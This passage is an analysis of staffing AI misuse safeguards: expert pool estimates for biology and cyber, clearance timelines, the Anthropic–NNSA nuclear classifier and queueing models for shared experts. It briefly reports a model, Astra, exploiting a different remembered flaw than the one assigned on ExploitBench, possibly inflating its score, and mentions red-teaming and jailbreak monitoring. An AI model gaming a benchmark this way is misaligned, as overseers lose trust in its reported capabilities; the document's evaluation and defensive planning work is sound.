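The resulting range of 4 to 144 people is too wide to be of much use, but all five guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them as squares on a logarithmic scale gives a more plausible range of about 9 to 57. The errors may well not be independent, and if government employees are both harder to hire and slower to get permission, the true number is probably in the lower half.

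A developer could replace the last three guesses with a survey asking people with the right knowledge and experience whether they are available, free of conflicts of interest and allowed to help. Based on the guesses in the middle column, about 7 in 100 would say yes. If 7 of 100 people surveyed did, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 3% to 14%, which is as wide as the range of the combined guess in the table. The survey would still be worth doing, because its range would be based on real answers.

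### How much the weapons filter matters

If the experts don't need experience with weapons, the same calculation gives about 700 people instead of 22. The size of the pool therefore depends mostly on the task the developer needs them for.

Describing the attacker and settling the boundary cases in the rules probably require experts from the smaller pool. Together, these tasks take 140 hours in the sample budget, which requires four people working up to 40 hours each. Checking training examples takes 200 hours and requires five people, but the developer can look for them among the 700. Grading and red-teaming fall between these two cases. If they also required experts from the smaller pool, the developer would need nine people from it for a total of 340 hours.

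On these numbers, a single developer could probably staff one biology safeguard. Finding four people out of 22 is manageable, but finding nine would be difficult. If the number of available people is at the bottom of the plausible range, nine would be all of them, leaving nobody for the capability assessment, which needs some of the same people to serve as graders.

The headcounts provide a rough check on these estimates. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to get a human score for its virology test, so the larger pool must contain at least dozens of people. OpenAI's workshop had 25 guests, which suggests that the low end of the range for the smaller pool is too low. However, the guests included synthetic biologists and researchers in AI for biology, some of whom may never have studied weapons.

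For narrow subjects, the pool can be much smaller than either estimate. SecureBio has a test called World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world hold. If a classifier rule turns on a question like that, 700 virologists may not include anyone who can answer it. (GPT-5.6 Sol got 68% on this test.)

These numbers also change from year to year. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that the organization tripled its AI team in 2025, which allowed it to run several large projects at once. The new staff included engineers as well as scientists, so the number of biologists may have grown by less. Hiring a virologist from a university makes one more available for this work without increasing the total number of virologists.

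### Why a large cyber workforce contains few exploit experts

The cybersecurity workforce is much larger. ISC2, a professional association, estimated it at about 5.5 million people worldwide in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts more narrowly, put the number of information security analysts in the United States at about 183,000 that year. Most of these people do skilled work watching for alerts, managing passwords and access, installing updates or checking that a company follows the rules, but few have ever had to break into a modern browser.

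Judging an advanced exploit can involve more than checking whether the code runs. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra had working code after 29 hours that escaped the protections of a widely used browser. OpenAI's experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the security features of the version people use. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

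A program can make a similar mistake. In one task from ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI gave Astra a flaw from 2023 to exploit. Astra failed, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to break in. OpenAI believes that such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score on the test. To notice this, a reviewer has to read the model's work and recognize that it exploited the wrong flaw.

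Outside testers may also get results that are hard to compare with the developer's own. The security company Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI's experts reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets were different, so the findings can both be right. Only someone who knows how strong each target's defenses are can decide how much weight to give each finding.

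The same filter method gives a sense of how few people can do this. Again, every share is an assumption.

| Filter for cybersecurity | Assumed share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World workforce | | 5,500,000 | 5,500,000 | 5,500,000 |
| Find and exploit flaws as their main work | 1–3% | 55,000 | 95,000 | 165,000 |
| Have written working exploits for hardened targets | 1–3% | 550 | 1,650 | 4,950 |
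| Free in the weeks when the work has to happen | 5–10% | 28 | 117 | 495 |
| No conflict of interest | 50–80% | 14 | 74 | 396 |
| Permission from employer and government | 50–80% | 7 | 47 | 317 |

Two filters that each keep about 2% of people reduce 5.5 million to fewer than 2,000. A smaller share are free than in biology because software companies, governments and private buyers of exploits all pay well for this skill. Conflicts of interest are also more common, since an expert on a browser's weaknesses may well work for the company that makes it or may earn money from unfixed flaws. If the errors are independent, the plausible range is about 19 to 116 people.

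This pool is for judging attacks on the best-protected systems. Someone from the 95,000, or even a good analyst from the wider workforce, can handle many other cyber tasks, such as deciding whether a request to analyze malware looks like ordinary defensive work.

News reports about a cybersecurity skills shortage are a poor guide to the number of exploit experts. In 2024, ISC2 estimated that organizations worldwide needed 4.8 million more workers to defend themselves properly. Governments and companies could close most of that gap by training analysts and administrators, but this would hardly help an AI developer that needed someone to check an attack on a browser.

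## Planning work that needs clearances or classified knowledge

An expert who is qualified, willing and available may still have to wait for government permission before starting work. Often this is a security clearance, which lets a named person see classified information. Getting one can take longer than a developer has between noticing that a model may be dangerous and releasing it. Most safeguard work doesn't need a clearance, so a planner should first find out which tasks do.

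### Three obstacles that are easy to confuse

Some information is secret by law, and an AI developer cannot get it by hiring people who know it. A retired weapons designer who joins the company is still barred from sharing classified information with colleagues. The developer needs a government partner for work that depends on this information.

Other information is public but dangerous once collected. Each fact may be in a textbook or a journal, but someone who gathers the facts, corrects the mistakes and puts them in order has written a guide for an attacker. Nobody needs a clearance to do this. The developer has to decide who may see the result, as OpenAI did when it shared its detailed attack scenarios only with selected outsiders.

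Finally, governments have threat intelligence about particular attackers, such as which groups want a weapon and how far they have got. They keep it secret, partly to protect their sources. An employee with a clearance can read it but can't write what they learned into classifier rules that uncleared colleagues will read. Developers can buy some threat intelligence from private firms. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, work that probably requires no clearance. Those firms are less likely than governments to know about a foreign weapons program.

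### Why nuclear weapons are a special case

Nuclear weapons fall mostly under legal secrecy. The US rule covers a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as all information about:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium)
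- the use of that material to produce energy

The category leaves out anything the government has declassified, so universities can still teach reactor physics.

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Zhang and Henderson describe two cases in *AI “Born Secret”?*. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified the design. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from interviews and public material. A court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing his article, on the argument that combining the facts was what made them dangerous.

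The Act imposes criminal penalties for disclosure only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson nevertheless think a developer would probably be liable if its model combined public facts into Restricted Data. They argue by analogy with the *Progressive* case, which does not bind other courts.

The rule also affects how a developer can test its safeguards. A grading rubric that listed the correct details of a nuclear weapon would probably itself be Restricted Data, regardless of who wrote it or what sources they used.

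Biology has no such rule, and much of what an attacker would need is already in print. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a think tank report, gives the example of two Canadian scientists who recreated the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000. A developer can hire a virologist and discuss almost anything, so the main obstacle is that a collection of the answers would be dangerous. Governments also hold classified knowledge about biology, including intelligence on foreign programs. This knowledge would help most with describing how a capable attacker would proceed and least with checking training examples.

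Cybersecurity is similar because private researchers find many software flaws and don't need a clearance to check whether an exploit works on a test machine. Secrecy matters more when an intelligence agency knows about a flaw it hasn't disclosed or about the methods of a particular foreign hacking group.

### How Anthropic and the US government built a nuclear classifier

Anthropic's partner for nuclear work was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. They worked in five steps:

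1. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, and they later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before. It did not disclose the findings.
2. After a year of this testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators. These are signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy.
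3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic revised it, and they repeated the cycle.
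5. By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

Anthropic found the technical work easier than getting a national security agency and a private company to work together. NNSA could not reveal its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Synthetic prompts solved both problems because they contained no NNSA secrets or user conversations.

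The indicators let engineers without clearances build the filter, because each one describes what a dangerous conversation looks like without giving the correct answers. The actual list isn't public, but a hypothetical entry might describe a user who starts with coursework on reactors and moves on to weapon design. An engineer can recognize that change of subject without knowing whether the model's reply about the weapon is right. NNSA does know, but it only has to tell the engineers whether the label was correct.

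The US government has already used this idea with its own staff. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* helps people notice documents that may contain nuclear secrets but lack the proper markings. It isn't a guide to what is classified, and readers have to pass any suspicious document to someone with more authority.

Indicators also have limits. If the importance of a topic is itself secret, NNSA may have to leave that topic off the list, and Anthropic's engineers wouldn't know about the gap. The engineers also can't work out alone why a label is wrong, so each round of corrections takes some of NNSA's time. Indicators are little use for capability assessment, which requires judging whether the model's answers would work, and that assessment stayed with cleared staff in the Top Secret environment.

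### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in the test, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent if the test contained many more harmful prompts than harmless ones.

There were no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). The table shows one set of whole numbers that fits all three results and a total above 300.

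| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 0 | 219 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 85 | 97 |
| Total | 231 | 85 | 316 |

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, and was later corrected.

A test of this size can show that the classifier works on clear cases. With 12 misses in 231, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 91% to 97%. The false alarm rate is much less certain, because a true rate of up to about 3.5% is compatible with finding none in 85 harmless prompts. That could mean as many as 35,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The latest general classifiers from Cunningham and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic would need about 6,000 harmless prompts without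 a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the nuclear classifier's rate is that low.

Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A program that flagged everything would have scored 73% on this test. On real traffic, where almost nobody is trying to build a nuclear weapon, a program that flagged nothing would score close to 100%. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are therefore more useful than the 96% overall accuracy.

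These intervals also assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts, and Anthropic found that real traffic was more complex. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second Anthropic tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately worrying, and a real attacker would try to disguise their purpose.

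### Doubts about the classifier's value

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and has called the project "security theater". The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* presents her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data. She reasons that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to give away and the classifier is pointless.

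The cases of Phillips and Morland partly answer this objection. Neither had access to classified documents, but both produced something the government wanted to keep secret. A model trained on public text could in principle do the same. The classifier can also be useful when the model's answers are worthless, because it may identify someone trying to build a weapon.

But a terrorist group without plutonium or enriched uranium would gain little from a better bomb design. Phillips wanted to show that the government needed stronger controls on plutonium, since a student could design a bomb. Zhang and Henderson similarly suggest that if models can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to focus on later steps than on restricting information.

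Outsiders can't judge how much the classifier reduces the danger because they can't see what NNSA learned when it tested Claude. NNSA helped build the classifier after a year of testing, which suggests that its staff saw some risk, though they may also have wanted an easy precaution. The project is better evidence that a government can guide a safeguard without revealing secrets than that this safeguard was badly needed.

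### How long a clearance takes

Published times for US clearances vary widely because they cover different stages and different sets of cases. In September 2026, ClearanceJobs reported contractor figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations. Those figures are averages across all cases and cover the whole process. Many other figures cover only the investigation, or only the fastest 90% of cases.

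| Clearance | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Top Secret, contractors | 243 days | Average for the whole process |
| US Secret, contractors | 197 days | Average for the whole process |
| US Top Secret, government-wide | 205 days | Whole process, late 2025 |
| US Secret, government-wide | 92 days | Whole process, late 2025 |
| US Top Secret, investigation only | 60 days | Fastest 90% of cases |
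| US Secret, investigation only | 40 days | Fastest 90% of cases |
| UK Developed Vetting (DV) | 95 days | Target for 85% of cases |
| UK Security Check (SC) | 25 days | Target for 85% of cases |

The government-wide figures come from Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, and the investigation times from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The government would probably treat a developer's employee as a contractor, so the safest planning figure for Top Secret is 243 days, made up of 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. The Department of Energy handles its own clearances for nuclear work and reports those times separately, as ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) describes.

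British clearances used to take much longer than the targets. *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), by the public spending watchdog, the NAO, found that 72% of the less demanding clearances took more than 25 days in 2022–23. Jarvis (2025) reported in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a minister's answer to Parliament, that the vetting service was meeting all its targets, and Jarvis (2026) repeated this in *Defence* in April. Outsiders can't check this because the government doesn't publish detailed times. Some employers also add their own stage. According to ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024), Britain's nuclear regulator aims to decide within 95 days after the vetting service finishes, which could bring the total to 190 days.

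#### Clearing a person

In both countries, an organization has to sponsor a person for a clearance and show that the job requires it. In Britain, according to UKSV's *How to use the NSVS Portal as a Sponsor*, the sponsor creates the applicant's account, checks their identity and employment history, and tracks the application. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers and other records, and an official decides whether to grant the clearance.

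The minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a US advisory committee on industrial security, record that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. Delay is therefore a bigger concern for a developer than refusal.

Someone who already has a clearance can be much quicker to bring in. The Performance Accountability Council reports that moving a vetted worker to a new organization within the Department of War takes about two days. About 80% of workers going through vetting can start their jobs on a preliminary decision, but that doesn't necessarily give them access to classified files.

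#### Clearing a firm

A US company needs a facility clearance to hold classified material, in addition to the clearances its staff hold. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a jobs site, lists having no genuine need for classified access among the main reasons for rejection. A developer that only thinks a clearance might be useful later could therefore be rejected.

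Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its governance documents and forms. Its key managers must go through vetting, and the company must disclose foreign ownership and influence. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that one broad disclosure question, about agreements with foreign persons, takes months of internal work to answer. The disclosure might be especially slow for an AI developer with foreign investors and customers.

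DCSA doesn't estimate how long a facility clearance takes overall. It aims to vet 90% of complete packages within 14 days, but many packages arrive incomplete. Older figures from JD Supra show that DCSA rejected more than half of sponsorship packages, and 70% of packages for initial or upgraded clearances.

#### Approving a secure room

According to GAO, the US Congress's auditor, people may store or use highly classified information only in a specially approved room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), so staff need one even to discuss it. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that getting a SCIF accredited takes 12 to 18 months. Classified computer systems also need approval, which takes DCSA 64 days on average.

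A developer may be able to use another organization's secure facility for classified work. A US pilot program lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own. Large AI companies may not qualify, but a small biosecurity consultancy working for them might. In Anthropic's nuclear project, NNSA staff did the classified testing, so Anthropic's engineers didn't have to.

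### Why a clearance begun at a threshold comes too late

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, 27 days after it announced that the model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The table shows when each kind of permission would have arrived if OpenAI had started the process on the day of the announcement, based on average US times and British target times. OpenAI may not have needed any of these permissions.

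| Process started on August 7, 2026 | Time | Ready | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring an existing US clearance | 2 days | August 9, 2026 | 25 days before |
| UK Security Check | 25 days | September 1, 2026 | 2 days before |
| UK Developed Vetting | 95 days | November 10, 2026 | 68 days after |
| US Secret | 197 days | February 20, 2027 | 170 days after |
| US Top Secret | 243 days | April 7, 2027 | 216 days after |
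| US secure room | 12–18 months | August 2027 to February 2028 | 11 to 17 months after |

Even the British Security Check would have left only two days for the work. To have someone with a new Top Secret clearance ready on August 7, OpenAI would have had to begin around December 7, 2025, before it deployed its first model at the lower High level for cybersecurity in February 2026.

Early warnings don't always leave enough time to get a clearance. In February 2025, OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached High capability in biology. At the current average processing time, a Top Secret application started in February would have taken until October.

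A developer that expects to need cleared staff has to start the clearance process before any test has shown a problem, perhaps a year ahead. But a sponsor must show a real need for the clearance, which is hard to do that early. The developer could instead hire someone who already has a clearance, or leave the classified work to people in government.

### Bringing government experts to the model

The US government has a body for this purpose, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024. Its first members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main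 body for testing advanced models, now leads the taskforce.

The members test models and assess risks together in areas such as nuclear, biological and chemical security and cybersecurity. They also develop new tests. Many of them already have clearances, secure rooms and access to their agencies' secrets, so a developer can supply the model and have them start without waiting 243 days for a clearance.

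CAISI extended this arrangement in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may join through TRAINS. Developers often provide model versions with fewer or no safeguards for this testing.

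A long list of agencies doesn't show how many weapons experts are available. Ten national laboratories joined at the start, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. According to PNNL (2024), its two representatives were an applied research psychologist and the head of its work on generative AI. They may be able to call on nuclear or biological specialists at the laboratory, but those specialists have other jobs, and the taskforce coordinates existing staff rather than adding to them. (CSIS wants TRAINS to test biological design tools too, and opposes proposed cuts to CAISI's budget.)

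Classified testing can also leave a developer with too little detail to act on. If evaluators report only that a model gives dangerous nuclear advice, engineers won't know which conversations to block. The nuclear classifier worked because NNSA turned its findings into indicators it could share. Before testing begins, a developer should ask what form the results will take and who will be allowed to read them. Other developers may learn even less. Miller (2026) reports in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

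### Sharing across borders

A British clearance doesn't give its holder access to American secrets, and nuclear information has extra protection. The restrictions on sending Restricted Data to other countries also apply to Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. According to the Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data*, this category covers information mainly about the military use of atomic weapons, which the Departments of Energy and Defense have moved out of the Restricted Data category.

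Britain and the United States have exchanged some nuclear weapons information under a defense agreement since 1958. But the agreement doesn't allow NNSA to send its test results to someone at UK AISI just because that person has Developed Vetting, still less to a developer's office in London. Both governments would have to approve the particular exchange and the people involved.

Unclassified methods can be easier to share than classified knowledge. Anthropic planned to share its nuclear classifier approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with NNSA in the same way. A developer in another country could copy the procedure, but it would also need a list of indicators and someone qualified to check the results. If NNSA could not help, the developer would have to ask its own government, and a country without nuclear weapons may have few people qualified to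 provide either.

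## Calculating how a shared pool of experts limits parallel work

A developer may find qualified, willing and cleared experts but have to wait for them to finish work on another company's safeguard. To estimate the delay, suppose ten experts each give 15 hours a week, and one safeguard takes 600 expert hours (the total of the sample budget), all before launch. Some tasks can't start until others finish, and the longest chain of such tasks takes four weeks even if nobody has to wait for an expert.

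The calculation uses three numbers:

- W is the total work in expert-weeks. An expert-week here is 15 hours, so one safeguard takes 40.
- m is the number of interchangeable experts, here 10.
- L is the length of the longest chain of dependent tasks, here 4 weeks.

### The shortest possible time

Even if the ten experts divide the work perfectly and are never idle, they need W/m = 40/10 = 4 weeks. They also can't finish before the longest chain of tasks, which takes L weeks, because each task in the chain has to wait for the one before it. The project therefore takes at least W/m or L weeks, whichever is larger. Here both are four weeks.

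Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, derives the same two limits for a computer that splits a program among several processors. Dividing W by L gives the number of experts beyond which adding more can't lower the minimum time. For one safeguard, that number is 40 / 4 = 10. With 20 experts, W/m would fall to two weeks, but the chain would still take four weeks.

### How late a sensible schedule can finish

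The ten experts can finish in four weeks only if they all have work to do the whole time, and at the start they may not. In the sample budget, four experts spend 20 hours each describing how an attacker would proceed, and most of the other work depends on these descriptions. At 15 hours a week, this takes them about 1.3 weeks, during which the other six have nothing to do. The remaining 520 hours take about 3.5 more weeks if they are divided evenly among all ten, so the safeguard is ready after about 4.8 weeks.

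Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, worked out how bad such delays can get. As long as nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start, the work takes at most W/m + (1 − 1/m)L. For one safeguard that is 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 weeks. The proof has four steps:

1. Start from the task that finishes last, and look back to the most recent time before it began when some expert was idle. The task can't have been ready then, or the idle expert would have taken it. So somebody was working on a task that had to come first.
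2. Repeat this from that earlier task. The result is a chain of dependent tasks, and whenever any expert is idle, another is working on a task in the chain.
3. The chain lasts at most L weeks, and at most m − 1 experts can be idle during it. Idle time therefore adds up to at most (m − 1)L, or 9 × 4 = 36 expert-weeks.
4. Work and idle time together come to at most 40 + 36 = 76 expert-weeks. Ten experts get through that in 7.6 weeks.

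The bound depends on any expert being able to do any task, all experts working at the same speed, and a single expert completing each task without interruption in a fixed time. It also depends on the experts doing all the work in the chain. If engineers do part of it, such as training the classifier, all ten experts may be idle at once, and the safer bound is W/m + L, or eight weeks. *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops* (Chen, 2025) proves this version by adding the time when everyone is busy, which can't exceed W/m, to the time when somebody is idle, which can't exceed L because the longest remaining chain gets shorter throughout.

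The order of the tasks can greatly affect how long the work takes. In one of Graham's examples, three workers have six tasks that take one unit of time each and a seventh that takes three. They finish after five units if they leave the long task until last, but after three if one of them starts it at once. A developer should therefore be wary of leaving a long piece of red-teaming until the end if it could start earlier.

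Adding workers, shortening tasks or removing a dependency can make the whole job finish later, an effect that Graham credits to an earlier report by Richards. Each change alters who is free and when, so a worker may start a minor task just before an important one becomes ready. But if the only change is adding workers, some order of tasks will always finish the job no later than before. A planner who adds experts should therefore recheck the order of tasks.

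### Three safeguards at once

Suppose three developers each need a safeguard and start on the same day. The total work is 120 expert-weeks, so the ten experts need at least 12 weeks. The longest chain is still four weeks, because the three chains can run at the same time. Graham's upper bound is 12 + 3.6 = 15.6 weeks.

When each developer finishes depends on how the experts divide their time:

| | First safeguard | Second safeguard | Third safeguard | Average |
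|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, at best | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 | Week 8 |
| Equal shares | Near week 12 | Near week 12 | Near week 12 | Near week 12 |

With equal shares, each safeguard gets 50 hours a week and takes 12 weeks to reach 600. Two developers finish later than they would have if the experts had taken the projects in turn, and the third finishes no sooner. Equal sharing can happen without anyone choosing it, for example if each expert agrees to give five hours a week to each of three companies. Taking the projects in turn is faster on average, but someone has to decide who goes first.

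Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) describes the same problem inside companies, where managers start new projects to fill idle time and end up with too few people on each. It explains the delay with Little's law, a formula from the study of queues. The average time a job takes equals the number of jobs in progress divided by the rate at which they finish. The ten experts finish one safeguard every four weeks, so with three in progress, each takes an average of 12 weeks.

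Some overlap between projects helps. If the first safeguard takes 4.8 weeks because of its slow start, and the experts finish each safeguard before starting the next, the three are done after 4.8, 9.6 and 14.4 weeks. If the six experts who are idle at the beginning instead started describing the attackers for the other two projects, the three would be done after about 4.8, 8.5 and 12 weeks.

The next table shows how the bounds change with the size of the pool.

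| Experts | One safeguard, at least | One safeguard, at most | Three safeguards, at least | Three safeguards, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 weeks | 11.2 weeks | 24 weeks | 27.2 weeks |
| 10 | 4 weeks | 7.6 weeks | 12 weeks | 15.6 weeks |
| 20 | 4 weeks | 5.8 weeks | 6 weeks | 9.8 weeks |
| 30 | 4 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 4 weeks | 7.9 weeks |
| 40 | 4 weeks | 4.9 weeks | 4 weeks | 6.9 weeks |

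It would take at least 30 experts to finish all three in four weeks, about as long as OpenAI had between its announcement about Astra and the release. That is more than the middle estimate of 22 available people with experience of weapons or threat assessment. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortage, since people without that experience could do much of the work in the sample budget.

### When projects arrive at random

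Developers don't usually all start on the same day. *From Project to Process Management*, a study of product development, treats engineers as workstations and projects as jobs that move between them. Each job is either being worked on or waiting in a queue. A shared pool of experts is similar, and the simplest queueing model gives a rough estimate of how long developers will wait.

TU Eindhoven's *The M/M/1 system* describes that model. Jobs arrive at random, their lengths vary randomly around an average, and a single server handles them in the order they arrive. Here the server is the whole pool of ten experts, which takes four weeks on average per safeguard. The symbol ρ (rho) stands for the share of time the pool is busy.

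The formula can be derived by measuring time in units of one average job. A new arrival waits for the jobs already there, which take one unit each on average, and then needs one unit for itself. If S is the average total time, then by Little's law the average number of jobs present is ρS. So S = ρS + 1, which gives S = 1/(1 − ρ). Subtracting the job's own unit leaves a mean wait of ρ/(1 − ρ).

| Share of time busy | Safeguards a year | Mean wait, in average jobs | Mean wait, in weeks |
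|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 11.7 | 9 | 36 |
| 95% | 12.4 | 19 | 76 |

Booking 90% of the experts' time instead of 80% adds only slightly more than one safeguard a year, but raises the mean wait from 16 weeks to 36. The wait grows because experts can't save unused hours from quiet months for busy ones. After a busy month, they can clear the backlog only in their spare time, and they have half as much of it at 90% as at 80%.

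Harvard Business Review describes a large drug company whose animal testing department was judged on how fully it used its resources, so it kept them busy. Scientists waited three to four months for tests that took a little more than a week to perform. In the simple model, a delay that long would mean the department was busy slightly more than 90% of the time. In surveys of product-development managers on executive courses, the average manager kept capacity use above 98%.

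A developer with a fixed release date can also go wrong by planning around the mean total time, because in this model about one job in seven takes more than twice that long.

The long waits in the table are averages over many years, not forecasts, and a pool that handles about ten safeguards a year would take a long time to reach them. A developer facing a 36-week wait would also do something else first, such as blocking more requests than necessary or using less qualified people. The model is more useful for showing that delays grow quickly before a pool is fully booked.

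#### Why clustered releases wait longer

Suppose every safeguard takes the experts exactly four weeks and 12 arrive each year. If they arrive at even intervals, none has to wait. If three arrive together at the start of each quarter, the first starts at once, the second waits four weeks and the third waits eight. The experts are busy for 48 weeks of the year in both cases.

Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System* gives an approximate formula that accounts for this. It multiplies ρ/(1 − ρ) by the average of two measures of variability, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for job lengths. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If every job takes the same time, the job-length measure is 0 and the wait halves. Clustering raises the arrival measure because many gaps are close to zero and a few are very long.

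If the pool is busy 80% of the time and every safeguard takes exactly four weeks, projects that arrive at random, one at a time, wait eight weeks on average. If they arrive at random in groups of three, each group acts like one 12-week job and waits 24 weeks on average. Projects within a group also wait for each other, which adds an average of four weeks. The average wait per project is therefore 28 weeks, for the same amount of work.

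AI releases probably cluster, since developers watch their rivals and may rush to respond to a new model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects overlapped in August and September 2026, but two months is too short a period to measure how strongly releases cluster.

### How much faster tools can help

Speeding up the work that doesn't need experts' judgment can relieve the shared pool, but Amdahl's law limits the gain. The law is named after Amdahl, whose 1967 paper, *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was about computers. UMSL's *Moore's Law* gives the usual form: a job can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − P), where P is the share of the job that benefits from the improvement.

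If experts must do 30% of the 600 hours of work, P is 0.7 and the maximum speedup is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 times. A tool that did the other 420 hours of work instantly would still leave 180 hours for experts. A tool that did that work ten times faster would bring the total to 222 hours, a speedup of about 2.7 times.

The 30% is an assumption. In the sample budget, describing the attacker and writing the rules take 140 hours, or 23% of the total. If only those tasks had to stay with experts, the limit would be 4.3. Adding the experts' share of red-teaming brings the hours that must stay with experts to 220, or 37%, and lowers the limit to 2.7.

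Saving expert hours also doesn't always shorten the schedule by as much. At 180 hours per safeguard, three safeguards need 540 hours, which ten experts could work through in 3.6 weeks instead of 12. But the longest chain of steps still takes four weeks unless the tool shortens it too. A single safeguard would therefore still take at least four weeks, even though the experts' work on it falls from four weeks to just over one.

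Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of work stays the same. A developer that can check examples ten times faster may decide to check ten times as many, which may improve the safeguard but won't make it ready any sooner.

### Why new experts slow the work at first

A developer could also bring in more people, but Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1970s book about managing software projects, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". This is known as Brooks's law. The people already on the project have to train the newcomers and divide the work again, which takes time from the work itself. In the book's example, a manager adds two people to a project that was estimated at 12 person-months and has fallen behind. An experienced colleague spends a month training them, so the project loses three person-months that nobody had planned for.

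The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) treats training as an investment that takes effort now and returns more later. Whether training is worthwhile depends on how much work is left. Suppose four new experts join the pool of ten. For the first two weeks, each newcomer takes 15 hours a week of an existing expert's time and produces nothing. After that, each newcomer works 15 hours a week like everyone else.

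| | Hours a week on safeguards |
|---|---|
| Before the newcomers arrive | 150 |
| During the two weeks of training | 90 |
| After training | 210 |

Training takes 120 hours of the pool's time. The newcomers then add 60 hours a week, so they make up for the lost time two weeks after training ends. With a single safeguard, the work finishes in week 4 whether or not newcomers arrive on the first day. If they arrive after week 2, it finishes in about week 4.6, which is the kind of delay Brooks's law describes. With three safeguards, newcomers who arrive on the first day move the completion of the last safeguard from week 12 to about week 9.7.

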